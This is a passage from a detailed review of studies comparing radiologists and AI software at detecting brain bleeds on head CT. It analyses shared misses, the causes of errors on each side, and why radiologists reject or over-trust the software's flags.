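The paper concludes more optimistically that AI and radiologists "often make non-overlapping errors". For Aidoc this is partly right. The software found 17 of the first reader's 24 misses (71%), so it could help a radiologist, but it would be expected to find 22 if its errors were independent of the reader's. The first reader missed 14% of all bleeds but 41% of those that Aidoc missed, so the two tended to miss the same bleeds.

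The second radiologist missed only eight bleeds, all of which the first had also missed. Aidoc missed two of the eight (0.8 expected) and product B missed five (2.9 expected), differences that chance could easily explain. When both radiologists missed a bleed, the researchers could find it only if at least one of the three programs flagged it. Both comparisons therefore leave out any bleed that all five missed, which would be among the 3,517 scans that nobody rechecked.

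The researchers think those scans are unlikely to hide any important bleeds. They may be right, but agreement among five readers is less reassuring if all five have trouble with the same faint bleeds. Two readings can miss a bleed, as happened with the eight that both radiologists missed.

The Stockholm figures also make the guess of about 27 shared misses in Berlin a little more credible, though it still rests on 13 bleeds. For the first reader and Aidoc in Stockholm, the capture–recapture formula predicts 1.2 shared misses, but the study found seven. The formula was too low by nearly the same factor in Geneva, where it predicted one shared miss and there were six.

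### What if a scan counts as positive when either one finds the bleed?

The Stockholm researchers also calculated how well a radiologist and the software could do together, counting a bleed as found if either had detected it. On her own, the first reader found 152 of the 176 bleeds, a sensitivity of 86.4%. Adding the 17 that only Aidoc found brings the total to 169, or 96.0%. Specificity stays at the first reader's 99.4%.

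The specificity stays the same because the researchers assumed that the radiologist dismisses every false flag, so none of Aidoc's 39 false flags counts against the pair. They also assumed that she accepts every correct flag, even on scans where she has just looked and found no bleed. They describe the result as an upper bound that leaves out alert fatigue and automation bias.

In practice, the software would have flagged up to 56 scans that the first reader considered clear, and she would have had to work out which 17 flags were correct. If she had accepted only nine of those 17, the pair's sensitivity would have been 91.5%. If she had accepted every flag, it would have been 96.0%, as in the model, but her false positives would have risen from 21 to as many as 60. Specificity would still have been at least 98.4% because 3,726 scans had no bleed, but as many as 39 more patients could have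 had an unnecessary repeat scan or gone without a drug they needed.

Shared misses limit even this ideal radiologist's sensitivity. She and Aidoc missed seven of the same bleeds. If their misses had been independent, they would have shared only two or three, and their combined sensitivity would have been 98.7%. With product B, the first reader's sensitivity would rise only from 86.4% to 88.1%, even if she judged every flag correctly.

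In the model, the software looks about as good as a second radiologist. The second reader found 168 bleeds (a sensitivity of 95.5%), one bleed fewer than the first reader and Aidoc together. But the second reader's result comes from clinical work, mistakes included, while the result for the first reader and Aidoc comes from a calculation that assumes no mistakes in handling flags. The study was also too small to show that either arrangement is better. The software can flag a scan within minutes, whereas the second radiologist might not read it for days. Adding Aidoc to the second reader gives the highest sensitivity in the study, 98.9%, with two known bleeds still missed.

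The calculation assumes that the first reader would have found the same 152 bleeds with the software running. She might have found fewer if she had come to rely on it.

### No shared misses in Moscow

In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025), the radiologists and the software missed none of the same bleeds. Between April 2022 and December 2024, 67 Moscow hospitals ran three Russian AI products on 439,542 head CTs. Each month, two experts reviewed a random sample of 80 scans for each product in use, for a total of 3,409 scans. They found 1,101 bleeds, of which the radiologists had missed 12 and the software 45.

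Khoruzhaya and colleagues call this complete complementarity and take it as a sign that radiologists and the software make errors for different reasons. But there were so few misses that an overlap was unlikely anyway. If the misses were unrelated, we would expect about 0.5 shared misses (12 × 45 / 1,101), and a study would find none about six times in ten. Finding none therefore doesn't suggest that the software is especially good at detecting the bleeds that radiologists overlook.

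Finding no shared misses doesn't rule out a considerable overlap, either. If the software were three times as likely to miss a bleed that the radiologists had missed, as the Geneva and Stockholm results suggest, a study of this size would still find no shared misses about one time in five. Khoruzhaya and colleagues calculate that the software's true miss rate on the radiologists' misses could be as high as 26.5%, more than six times its overall rate of 4.1%. Their interval therefore includes an overlap larger than the one in Geneva. They use it to predict between zero and three shared misses in similar conditions, and a combined sensitivity of at least 99.7%, but they still write "complete complementarity" in the abstract and the conclusion.

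The study had too few bleeds for zero shared misses to be surprising. If radiologists and the software missed bleeds independently, studies with about 6,700 bleeds, six times as many, would average three shared misses, and only about 5% of them would have none.

The design also complicates the comparison. Radiologists in Geneva and Stockholm worked without the software, but those in Moscow could look at its results while writing their reports. Using the results was optional, and the paper does not report who did. If some radiologists followed correct flags, they avoided misses that would otherwise have counted as bleeds found only by the software. The remaining misses should then have been mostly bleeds that the software had also missed, but it had flagged all 12. Khoruzhaya and colleagues write that the radiologists had the results but "for unknown reasons, did not utilize them".

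The other problem is the reference standard. The experts looked at every sampled scan, including those that the radiologist and the software had both called clear, so they could have found bleeds that both had missed. But they could see both answers, and an expert who sees two negative results may not search as hard for a bleed. The paper's figures imply that the radiologist and the software gave the same answer on 3,055 scans (1,044 positive and 2,011 negative), and that the experts agreed with them on all of these. The matching answers may all have been right, but in Geneva, where the attendings never saw the software's answer, they found six bleeds among about 1,700 scans that the resident and the software had both called clear.

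The experts also excluded any scan they couldn't agree on. The paper doesn't report how many there were, but experts are most likely to disagree about a faint smudge, the sort of bleed that a radiologist and a program might both miss.

The high overall agreement between the radiologists and the software doesn't show whether they miss the same bleeds. Khoruzhaya and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.776. Kappa measures how much two readers agree beyond chance, from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. It includes every kind of disagreement, and 305 of the 354 disagreements in Moscow were software flags that the radiologists had not accepted. Kappa also depends only on the two sets of answers, so it would have been the same if some of the 2,011 scans that both called clear had contained bleeds.

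Of those 305 flags, 12 were correct and 293 were false alarms. A radiologist who ignored every flag on a scan she thought was clear would have been right 96% of the time, which may be one reason correct flags go unheeded. Radiologists probably rejected some of the 305 flags and never opened others, but the study can't separate the two. Someone would have had to check about 25 flags to find each of the 12 missed bleeds. In Stockholm, that ratio was at most 3.3 to one for Aidoc and the first reader.

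### The studies side by side

In two smaller studies, an expert also reread every scan. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*, from Poitiers in France, residents worked without the software between midnight and 8:29 a.m. Two experts who did not know the software's results later reviewed all the scans. This is probably the best design of the studies here, but only 21 of the night scans showed a bleed. The residents missed three of them and the software missed two, including one that both missed. Even if the misses were independent, about 27% of such studies would have at least one shared miss.

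Kiefer, Kopp and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model*, tested Siemens software that runs on the CT scanner itself, at a hospital in Erlangen. The radiologists could not see its results. Two experts who knew the patients' later course reread all 432 scans from 2021 and found bleeds in four whose reports had mentioned none. The software missed only one of the 52 bleeds, a spot measuring 4 by 2 mm. It is unclear from the paper whether the radiologists missed this bleed too, so they and the software shared at most one miss, and the software found at least three of the four bleeds that the radiologists had overlooked.

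| Radiologist and software | Bleeds | Missed by radiologist | Missed by software | Shared misses expected | Shared misses found | Bleeds the reference standard could not detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, residents and Aidoc | 331 | 12 | 53 | 1.9 | 6 | Any that the attending missed as well |
| Stockholm, first reader and Aidoc | 176 | 24 | 17 | 2.3 | 7 | Any that all five readers missed |
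| Stockholm, first reader and product B | 176 | 24 | 64 | 8.7 | 21 | Same |
| Stockholm, second reader and Aidoc | 176 | 8 | 17 | 0.8 | 2 | Same |
| Stockholm, second reader and product B | 176 | 8 | 64 | 2.9 | 5 | Same |
| Poitiers, residents at night and qER | 21 | 3 | 2 | 0.3 | 1 | Any that both experts missed |
| Erlangen, final reports and Siemens | 52 | 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 or 1 | Any that both experts missed |
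| Moscow, reports and three products | 1,101 | 12 | 45 | 0.5 | 0 | Any that the experts missed after seeing two negative answers, or could not agree on |

The four Stockholm rows use the same bleeds and the same readers, so they are not independent evidence. The table leaves out Würzburg, where Tombach and colleagues do not explain three of the 15 report misses. If the software also missed those three bleeds, there would be three shared misses, compared with 1.0 expected. But nobody there reread the scans that the report and the software had both called clear, so it is hard to see how anyone could have found shared misses. The researchers warn that bleeds missed by both could bias their results.

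Nearly all the gaps in the table's last column probably make the overlap look smaller than it is, because a bleed that the reference standard misses is usually one that the radiologist and the software missed too. The main exception is when the person who sets the standard reports a bleed that isn't there, which can then be counted as a miss by both the radiologist and the software. This is a greater concern in Geneva, where one attending decided, than in Stockholm, where a neuroradiologist decided the cases that were still uncertain after the first review.

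Studies of this size can reveal a large overlap, but they can't show that there is none. Amoei and colleagues suggest, for example, that a hospital should reject a model if it and the doctors are wrong together more than 1.2 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. At the error rates in their example, a pair with independent errors would pass that test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. About seven shared errors would be expected in the smaller audit, and only one row in the table has a higher expected number. So the six shared errors in Geneva and the seven in Stockholm are stronger evidence than the zero in Moscow.

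### How much an unflagged scan should reassure a radiologist

The overlap matters most when neither the radiologist nor the software finds a bleed. In Geneva, about 1 in 150 of the scans that residents called clear had a bleed. Among those that the software had not flagged either, the rate was about 1 in 290, because the software missed half of the bleeds that the residents had missed. If its misses had been independent of theirs, the rate would have been about 1 in 900.

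Radiologists may not allow for the overlap between their own misses and the software's. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists treated their own information and the AI's prediction as statistically independent. A radiologist who does this with head CTs will take an unflagged scan as stronger confirmation that there is no bleed than it is. However, the radiologists in the experiment also gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, which would make them less likely to be reassured by an unflagged scan and less likely to change their minds when a flag is right.

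## Why would a radiologist and a program miss different bleeds?

In Geneva, the residents and the software missed the same bleeds more often than chance would explain, but of the 59 bleeds that at least one of them missed, the other found 53. Radiologists overlook some bleeds through lapses of attention, which software doesn't have, while software fails to flag some that a radiologist can identify from an earlier scan or another view. Researchers have measured parts of this explanation, but much of it is inference. None of the studies here recorded both a radiologist's eye movements and a program's internal scores for the same bleeds.

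### Looking at a bleed without reporting it

The standard account of how radiologists miss things comes from chest X-rays. In the 1970s, Kundel and Nodine recorded radiologists' eye movements as they searched films for small lung nodules. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes the three kinds of miss that came out of this work. In a search error, the radiologist never looks at the nodule. In a recognition error, her eyes land on it briefly and move on. In a decision error, she looks at it for a long time or keeps returning to it, but doesn't report it, presumably because she has judged it harmless. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, Kundel and Nodine set the boundary between recognition and decision errors at 600 milliseconds of looking.

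Venjakob, Marnitz and colleagues (2016) applied the same division to head CT in *Image size influences visual search and perception of hemorrhages*. They cut 18 subtle bleeds out of scans with several lesions and pasted them into ten normal scans. Twenty-one radiologists then scrolled through these and ten unaltered scans, circling any bleed they saw, while a camera tracked their eyes. Half the scans appeared 14 cm wide on the monitor and half 28 cm. Together, the radiologists missed a bleed 32 times out of 378 (8.5%). A miss counted as a recognition error if the radiologist had looked at the bleed for less than one second, and as a decision error if they had looked for longer.

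| Type of miss | Chest X-rays | Head CT, large images | Head CT, small images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search: never looked at the spot | about 30% | 5 of 20 | 3 of 12 |
| Recognition: looked only briefly | about 25% | 3 of 20 | 8 of 12 |
| Decision: looked longer, did not report it | about 45% | 12 of 20 | 1 of 12 |

In 24 of the 32 misses, the radiologist had looked at the bleed. The split between recognition and decision errors is much less certain, because it nearly reversed when the image size changed. Venjakob and colleagues also found that radiologists often identified a bleed correctly in under a second, so a one-second cutoff between the two may be too long for scans that people scroll through. The mix of errors also differs for other kinds of scan. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that decision errors were fairly rare in one study of lung CT,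 and search errors almost absent in a study of virtual colonoscopy. The head CT readers also knew they were looking for bleeds, and they couldn't zoom in or adjust the contrast as they would at work.

A radiologist probably can't tell afterward which kind of error she may have made. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then tried to mark where they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else might have looked. In another experiment, 20 of 24 radiologists searching lung CTs for nodules failed to notice a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had inserted, although their eyes rested on it for a third of a second on average.

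*Error and discrepancy in radiology* attributes 60–80% of all radiology errors to perception, meaning that the radiologist fails to identify an abnormality that is visible in retrospect. Without eye tracking, someone who reviews a report that omits an abnormality can't tell whether the radiologist never noticed it or looked at it for three seconds and dismissed it. The 60–80% may therefore include some decision errors, which would help reconcile it with the large share of decision errors on chest X-rays.

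A program should be good at catching search errors because it runs the same calculation on every part of the scan. It may also catch some recognition errors. But nobody ran a program on the scans in the eye-tracking experiment, so we don't know how many of the 32 missed bleeds it would have flagged.

### Misses after a first finding

Radiologists are more likely to miss an abnormality when they have already found another one in the same image. They call this satisfaction of search, because early researchers assumed that a radiologist who had found something was satisfied and stopped looking. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews the evidence, much of which is against that explanation. In one study, radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with several abnormalities as on those with one. A later study found shorter searches,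 but it gave radiologists at most 30 seconds, and they ran out of time on more than 80% of trials.

There are two other explanations. Finding one target may prepare people to notice similar targets and make them worse at noticing different ones. Or keeping the first target in mind may use up attention and memory. In laboratory searches for simple shapes, people missed fewer second targets when the first disappeared from the screen after they found it, which favors the memory explanation. All three explanations have some support, but none accounts for all the results.

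Most of this work used X-rays or artificial displays, but the Würzburg audit contains a hint of the same effect on head CT. On 294 scans that the Siemens prototype had correctly flagged for bleeding, the radiologists' reports named 158 of 202 subarachnoid bleeds and 52 of 73 intraventricular ones. The reports missed bleeding entirely on only 12 of these scans, so at least 32 of the 44 unnamed subarachnoid bleeds were on scans where the radiologist had reported some bleeding. The radiologists may have overlooked these additional bleeds, or seen them and not thought them worth listing.

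Most figures on missed bleeds don't capture omissions like these because they count scans, not individual bleeds. A scan still counts as detected if the radiologist reports one bleed and overlooks another. The whole scan can become a miss only if the first finding is something other than blood, such as a skull fracture. Software that assesses each suspicious region separately shouldn't overlook a bleed because it has already found something else, although this is inferred from its design, not from test results.

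### Long shifts and nights

*Locations of Misidentified Intracranial Hemorrhage* summarizes the largest set of figures on head CTs read at night, which comes from Strub and colleagues (2007). Residents on call interpreted 22,590 head CTs, and later review found 1,037 discrepancies, of which 141 involved hemorrhage, or about 6 per 1,000 scans. The residents mostly missed subdural and subarachnoid bleeds. The missed subdural bleeds were most often along the falx or over the frontal lobes, and the missed subarachnoid bleeds were most often in the interpeduncular cistern, a small pocket of fluid in front of the midbrain.

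These figures show where residents overlook blood, but they can't show that tiredness was the cause because there was no daytime group for comparison. *Increased Error Rates in Preliminary Reports Issued by Radiology Residents* compared the hours within 12-hour overnight shifts in early 2010 and found more major errors after the tenth hour. This is more direct evidence, but it covers all of radiology. In Berlin, bleeds were missed outside working hours about as often as the number of those hours would predict. Fatigue probably makes radiologists miss more bleeds on head CT, but these studies don't measure how many more.

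A tired or interrupted radiologist can miss a bleed that she would normally find easily. Software should be best at catching these misses because it isn't affected by fatigue or interruptions. The 12 mm bleed in the brain tissue that a Geneva resident missed and the software flagged may be an example, though nobody recorded why the resident missed it.

### How a program loses a bleed

The first stage of Aidoc's software is a neural network that processes the scan in three dimensions and proposes regions that might be blood. According to Kundisch and colleagues, it learned from scans on which someone had outlined the blood. The second stage accepts or rejects each region, using older image-processing methods as well as features that the first network calculated. *Decreased Hospital Length of Stay for ICH and PE*, which describes the same design, reports that the training data included tens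 of thousands of CTs from many types of scanner.

Dividing the work into two stages allows the first to propose even doubtful regions. *Towards subject-level cerebral infarction classification of CT scans using convolutional networks* explains that in a similar program, which looks for brain tissue damaged by stroke, the first stage should have high sensitivity because a later stage can remove the false alarms. But the software finds a bleed only if the first stage proposes it and the second keeps it. If the first proposes 96% of bleeds and the second keeps 94% of those, the software finds about 90% (0.96 × 0.94).

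The second stage is most likely to discard a bleed that looks like a common false alarm. In Geneva, 35 of the software's 101 false alarms were thickened dura along the falx or the tentorium, the fold of dura between the main part of the brain and the cerebellum. The software also missed 19 fresh subdural bleeds, 2 to 5 mm thick, most of them along the same two folds. These errors would be expected if it had trouble telling thin blood from thick dura. Pedrini and colleagues had heatmaps for the scans the software flagged, but for the bleeds it missed they report only a negative result. Their study therefore can't show whether the first stage failed to propose these bleeds or the second rejected them.

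Other programs score each scan and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bleeds but also causes more false alarms. The newer Siemens prototype in Würzburg found more bleeds than the older one, but its false alarms on the same scans doubled from 22 to 44. Its developers had deliberately favored sensitivity, but they had also trained it on more scans, so the threshold can't explain the whole change.

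Tombach and colleagues also tested whether the newer prototype's misses were borderline cases. The prototype attaches a confidence score of 50% to 100% to each result, and they tried treating every scan with a score below 60% as positive. This reduced the missed bleeds from 20 to 16 but gave radiologists 73 more scans to check. (The paper's text puts the reduction at three, which doesn't match its totals.) The program had therefore classified most of the scans with missed bleeds as clear with a score of at least 60%, so a small change to the threshold would not have caught them.

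The Siemens program also works in a different order from Aidoc's. It first removes the skull from the images, then decides whether the scan as a whole shows a bleed, and outlines the blood only if it does. Removing the skull could conceivably also remove a thin layer of blood beside it, but the study doesn't test this.

### Earlier scans, other views and older blood

A radiologist can compare a scan with earlier ones. Kundisch and colleagues show two bleeds that the software missed, one in a ventricle and one in the temporal lobe of a patient who had had a stroke. Each was a bright spot that could have been calcium, but other scans from the same year showed that it wasn't. The software had analyzed only the single scan.

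Radiologists also view the head from the front and the side, which helps them find more bleeds, whereas programs usually work from axial (horizontal) slices. This difference may matter most for blood on the tentorium, which runs at a shallow angle to the slices and can blur into them. But the difference is easy to exaggerate. The Siemens prototypes also use front views, and a network that processes a stack of thin slices in three dimensions already receives the data used to build the other views. When slices are 5 mm thick, much of the fine detail is missing from every view.

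Knowing why a doctor ordered the scan might help too, but the Geneva figures don't show it. Residents found 96.4% of the bleeds when the doctor suspected bleeding and 97.1% when the doctor suspected a blocked artery. They found so many in both groups that a small benefit would have been hard to detect.

The clearest measured difference is in older blood, which becomes darker on CT as it breaks down. Of 12 subdural bleeds that were days to weeks old and were the only type of bleeding on the scan, the Geneva software found 4 and the residents found all 12. A program that relies on brightness has little to detect in such a bleed, but a radiologist can notice that something is pushing the brain away from the skull. The residents may have recognized the blood this way, but nobody asked them.

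A CT scan records more shades of gray than a person can distinguish, so the workstation displays only a selected range, called a window. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging quotes a warning that radiologists may miss a subdural bleed on a narrow brain window. A program may have an advantage here because it can work directly from the recorded values, although some developers also restrict the range.

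### Are the software's misses less serious?

In *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, Pettet, West and colleagues (2024) examined the bleeds that qER, a program from the Indian company Qure.ai, had missed. Medica, a British company that reads scans remotely for hospitals, uses qER. Thirty radiologists audited 1,315 head CTs that 44 hospitals had sent to Medica between September 2023 and January 2024. They found bleeds on 112 scans, of which version 2.0 of qER had flagged 96 and missed 16.

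Nine of the 16 bleeds the software missed were subarachnoid, and the auditors described eight of those nine as small or tiny. Four were subdural and three were in the brain tissue. The auditors didn't report any of the 16 as significant.

This is only partly reassuring. The auditors' form had no category for severity, and the paper doesn't define "significant" or report what happened to the patients. With only 16 misses, the true share of significant ones could be as high as about one in six. Four of the seven researchers work for Qure.ai. The audit also doesn't show that the original radiologists had found these bleeds. Each auditor looked at the images, then at the report and the software's result, and raised a discrepancy if they disagreed with the report. But Pettet and colleagues analyzed only the auditors' verdicts on the software.

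In Poitiers, 10 of the software's 11 misses were in the mildest grade of a brain injury scale. The eleventh was a small amount of blood in the ventricles of an 83-year-old who had fallen, spent four days under observation and needed no operation. The software's misses in Berlin were less consistently minor, and about half were at least 5 mm across. At the main hospital there, 29 patients with a bleed died, and the software had missed the bleed in three of them (10%), close to its miss rate for all bleeds. The deaths may have had other causes, but this rate does not suggest that the software missed mainly bleeds in patients who would do well.

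### What makes a bleed hard for both

Some bleeds barely show on the scan that both the radiologist and the program read. Each point in a CT image is an average over the thickness of the slice. If fresh blood is 30 units brighter than brain on the scanner's scale, a 1 mm layer of blood lying flat within a 5 mm slice raises the average by only 6 units, which random variation in the image can easily hide. Bone also distorts the X-ray beam, leaving streaks and false brightness near the skull.

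The Berlin figures are consistent with this. Artifacts such as streaks appeared on 16 of the 33 scans with a bleed that the software missed and 12 of the 29 with a bleed that the reports missed, compared with 11% of the scans on which the two agreed. But nearly all of the scans on which they agreed showed no bleed, and Kundisch and colleagues found no statistically significant link between artifacts and missed bleeds. Radiologists and software also miss bleeds in some of the same places. Strub's residents often missed subdural blood along the falx, as the Geneva software did. Pedrini and colleagues illustrate a bleed that software missed in the interpeduncular cistern, where Strub's residents most often missed subarachnoid blood.

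Programs may also miss some of the same bleeds as radiologists because they usually learn from scans that radiologists have labeled. For the program in *Precise diagnosis of intracranial hemorrhage and subtypes*, three experienced radiologists labeled scans from 2,836 people, and their majority decision became the label. If two of them overlooked a bleed, the program learned from that scan as an example without a bleed.

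A majority vote corrects occasional lapses, but not misses of bleeds that most radiologists find hard to see. If each of the three radiologists has a 10% chance of overlooking a certain bleed, and they err independently, at least two will overlook it only 2.8% of the time. If each has a 70% chance of overlooking a fainter bleed, the vote raises the error rate to 78%. A program trained on such labels can learn to find bleeds that a tired or distracted radiologist would miss, but also to ignore those that most radiologists can't see. None of these studies measured how many faint bleeds were mislabeled in the training scans, or how many shared misses those labels cause. Developers could check by labeling faint bleeds from an MRI or a later scan, on which the blood may be easier to see, and testing whether a program trained on those labels shares fewer misses with radiologists.

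## Why do radiologists reject flags that are correct?

Suppose 10,000 patients have a head CT and 500 of them have a bleed. The radiologist misses 25 of the bleeds. The software flags 18 of those 25 scans, but it also flags 285 of the 9,500 scans without a bleed, all of which she has correctly read as clear. She has 303 flags that contradict her reading, and only 18 of them, about 6%, are correct. If she rejects all 303, she will be right about 94% of them but will still have missed all 25 bleeds.

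The software in this example is fairly good. Its specificity is 97%, and if it finds 450 of the 500 bleeds, 61% of its flags are correct. But 432 of the correct flags are on scans where the radiologist has already found a bleed. She has to decide whether to change her mind only when the software flags a scan on which she found no bleed, and about 6% of those flags are correct.

The result in Geneva was almost the same, with 6 correct flags and 101 false alarms, and in Moscow 4% of the contradicting flags were correct (12 of 305). The share was much higher at other hospitals, at 25% in Berlin and 57% at Yale, where a radiologist who rejected every contradicting flag would have been wrong more often than right. A radiologist can't know how much to trust these flags unless someone has measured the share at her own hospital.

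The share of contradicting flags that are correct falls when bleeds are rarer, as positive predictive value does. If only 200 of the 10,000 patients had a bleed and all the error rates stayed the same, about 7 of 301 contradicting flags would be correct, or roughly 2%. Bleeds can be this uncommon in teleradiology. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, by Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, surveyed radiologists in that setting about an AI program that detects bleeds.

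### Checking a flag doesn't settle it

If the radiologist accepted all 303 flags, she would add 18 real bleeds and 285 false ones to her reports. That is worthwhile only if missing a bleed does at least about 16 times as much harm as reporting a false one. She would do better to look at each flagged scan again. Suppose she then recognizes 12 of the 18 real bleeds and mistakenly accepts only 5% of the false flags, or about 14. Fewer than half of the bleeds she adds are real, and she has still rejected six correct flags after checking every one.

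Correct flags are hard to recognize on a second look partly because false flags often mark the same places. On the falx, for example, the software mistakes thick dura for blood, and radiologists overlook real bleeds. A radiologist who has correctly learned that a flag on the falx usually means thick dura will sometimes dismiss a thin subdural bleed as a result.

She also gets little practice with correct flags. If she reads 20 head CTs each working day, a false flag will contradict her reading about every other day, and a correct one about every five or six weeks. Unless the patient has another scan or someone audits her reports, she may never find out which flags were correct.

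Even a later scan may not show whether a rejected flag was correct. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines flags for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs. When patients had a follow-up scan after a radiologist rejected a flag, the radiologist and the software both found no clot on 65.4% of the later scans, and both found one on 30.8%. (The 30.8% contradicts another sentence in the paper, which states that no radiologist later agreed with a repeated flag.) Some of those later clots may have been there at the first scan, in which case the radiologist had rejected a correct flag, but others may have formed between the scans. Some of the patients whose later scans were clear may also have had a clot that dissolved. The percentages could come from as few as 26 scans, and doctors probably rescan the patients they are most worried about, so these cases are weak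 evidence about rejected flags in general.

### An experiment with right and wrong advice

To study rejection properly, researchers need to know which advice was correct and what the same reader would have decided without it. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind with head CTs. The 125 participants, from ten countries, were either radiologists or "novices", the paper's term for other physicians and medical trainees. Each participant reviewed 50 cases, with a head CT and patient information, and decided whether there was a bleed.

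Each participant reviewed every case three times, in separate sessions and in random order. They had no AI advice in one session, the AI's prediction alone in another, and the prediction with annotations on the images in the third. They also rated their confidence and the usefulness of the advice. In Germany, the researchers recorded some participants' eye movements and asked some to think aloud.

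The experiment has since appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), a physician's summary of the published version, reports that 50 of the participants were radiologists and 75 were novices. The advice was right in 40 cases (80%) and wrong in 10 (20%).

Participants sometimes rejected correct advice (under-reliance) and sometimes followed wrong advice (over-reliance). Gaube and colleagues found that under-reliance harmed diagnostic performance more. Under-reliance was associated with high uncertainty, and annotating the images reduced under-reliance. The annotations also improved performance and confidence, particularly on difficult cases with a bleed.

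Yesil gives an odds ratio of 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28) for a right answer when readers had correct advice with annotations, compared with no advice. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A reader who got 80% of cases right unaided would have odds of 4 to 1, and multiplying them by 1.84 would raise her to about 88%. If she started at 60%, she would reach about 73%. The odds ratio leaves out the ten cases in which the advice was wrong, so it doesn't measure the overall benefit of using the software.

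Checking the annotations took time. Participants were on average 1.8 seconds faster per case with correct, annotated advice than without advice, but chance could explain the difference. Novices in particular rated annotated advice as more useful than a prediction alone.

### What "more harmful" means here

Because 80% of the advice was correct, participants had four times as many chances to reject correct advice (under-reliance) as to follow wrong advice (over-reliance). Someone who received 50 pieces of advice, rejected 10% of the correct ones and followed 30% of the wrong ones would make four mistakes by under-relying and three by over-relying, even though she was three times as likely to go wrong when the advice was wrong. If half the advice were wrong, the same person would make 2.5 mistakes by under-relying and 7.5 by over-relying. The finding that under-reliance did more harm therefore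 doesn't mean that doctors are generally too skeptical.

The comparison also depends on what counts as harm. A radiologist who ignores the software completely loses the benefit of its correct flags, but her patients are no worse off than if the hospital had never installed it. If she relies on it too much, she may abandon a correct reading and leave them worse off. Both problems matter to a hospital that is counting on the software to catch missed bleeds.

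The link between uncertainty and rejecting correct advice is hard to interpret. When the question is whether there is a bleed, anyone who rejects correct advice gives a wrong answer. People give more wrong answers on difficult cases and also feel less certain about them. Uncertainty might make people reject advice, or a faint bleed might cause both the uncertainty and the wrong answer. Either way, the result doesn't fit the idea that experts dismiss the software because they are overconfident.

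Annotations could reduce under-reliance by making the advice easier to check. If the software reports a bleed without showing where, the radiologist has to search the whole stack of images again and may overlook the same spot. With an annotation, she only has to decide whether the marked spot is blood. This should help most when she never looked there, and less when she has already examined the spot and judged it harmless. In the eye-tracking experiment by Venjakob and colleagues, radiologists had looked at most of the bleeds they missed.

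Annotations may also make people accept advice more readily, whether or not it is right. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes a 2024 experiment with chest X-rays in which physicians agreed with the AI more often and decided more quickly when it marked the part of the image its advice was based on. In Gaube's experiment, four-fifths of the advice was right, so someone who agreed more often would usually have improved. But a radiologist who accepted more of the 303 flags in the first example would mostly add false bleeds to her reports.

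In experiments in other specialties, clinicians have trusted AI both too little and too much. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations in which over 300 medical professionals gave their own answer before seeing the AI's advice, in six diagnostic settings including knee MRI and endoscopy. The advice raised accuracy by only two percentage points. Participants failed to use good advice more often than they followed bad advice, and this hurt their performance more. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists trusted the AI far too much. The 27 radiologists saw a deliberately wrong AI rating on 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the AI was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3%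 and 45.5%.

So radiologists don't have a fixed tendency to reject AI advice. The readers in Dratsch's study had to choose among several categories of suspicion, and a wrong suggestion can easily move someone to a neighboring category. Deciding whether a scan contains blood is a yes-or-no choice, and a doctor who has already given an answer may be more reluctant to change it.

### Two mistakes in combining a flag with a reading

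Agarwal and colleagues suggest why the same radiologists might trust AI both too little and too much. They recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI program's predictions and sometimes without. The program gave a probability for each finding, such as a 30% chance of an abnormal opacity in the lungs. The researchers judged the answers against the average opinion of five chest specialists.

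The program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they could see its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the program's shrank by 18.3%, but their average accuracy did not improve. The predictions made radiologists more accurate when the program gave a finding a very low probability, but less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. Radiologists who were uncertain without the predictions also became more accurate with them, while those who were already confident that there was nothing to find became less accurate.

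To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence by the rules of probability. Adapted to a flag on a head CT, their model is:

odds of a bleed after the flag = (odds from her own reading)^d × (strength of the flag)^b

The strength of a flag is how many times more often it appears when there is a bleed than when there isn't. The exponents b and d are the weights the radiologist gives to the software and to her own reading. A radiologist who reasons correctly gives both a weight of 1 and calculates the flag's strength given what she has already seen, because the software may be responding to the same thing.

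The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight (an estimated b of 0.26, compared with a d of 0.88) and wrongly treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist sees a faint bright line beside the falx in a patient who takes an anticoagulant. She thinks there is a 10% chance that it is blood before the software flags it. She would ignore the line if she put the chance below 20%, recommend a repeat scan between 20% and 60%, and report a bleed above 60%, in which case the patient's doctors would stop the drug.

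Across all scans, the software flags 90% of those with a bleed and 3% of those without, so a flag is 30 times as likely when there is a bleed. But the software reacts to the same brightness that made the radiologist suspicious, so its flag adds less to what she has already seen. Suppose it flags 60% of faint lines like the one she is looking at when they are blood and 15% when they aren't. A flag on this line is then only 4 times as likely if the line is blood.

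| How she combines the flag with her reading | Chance of blood | What she does |
|---|---|---|
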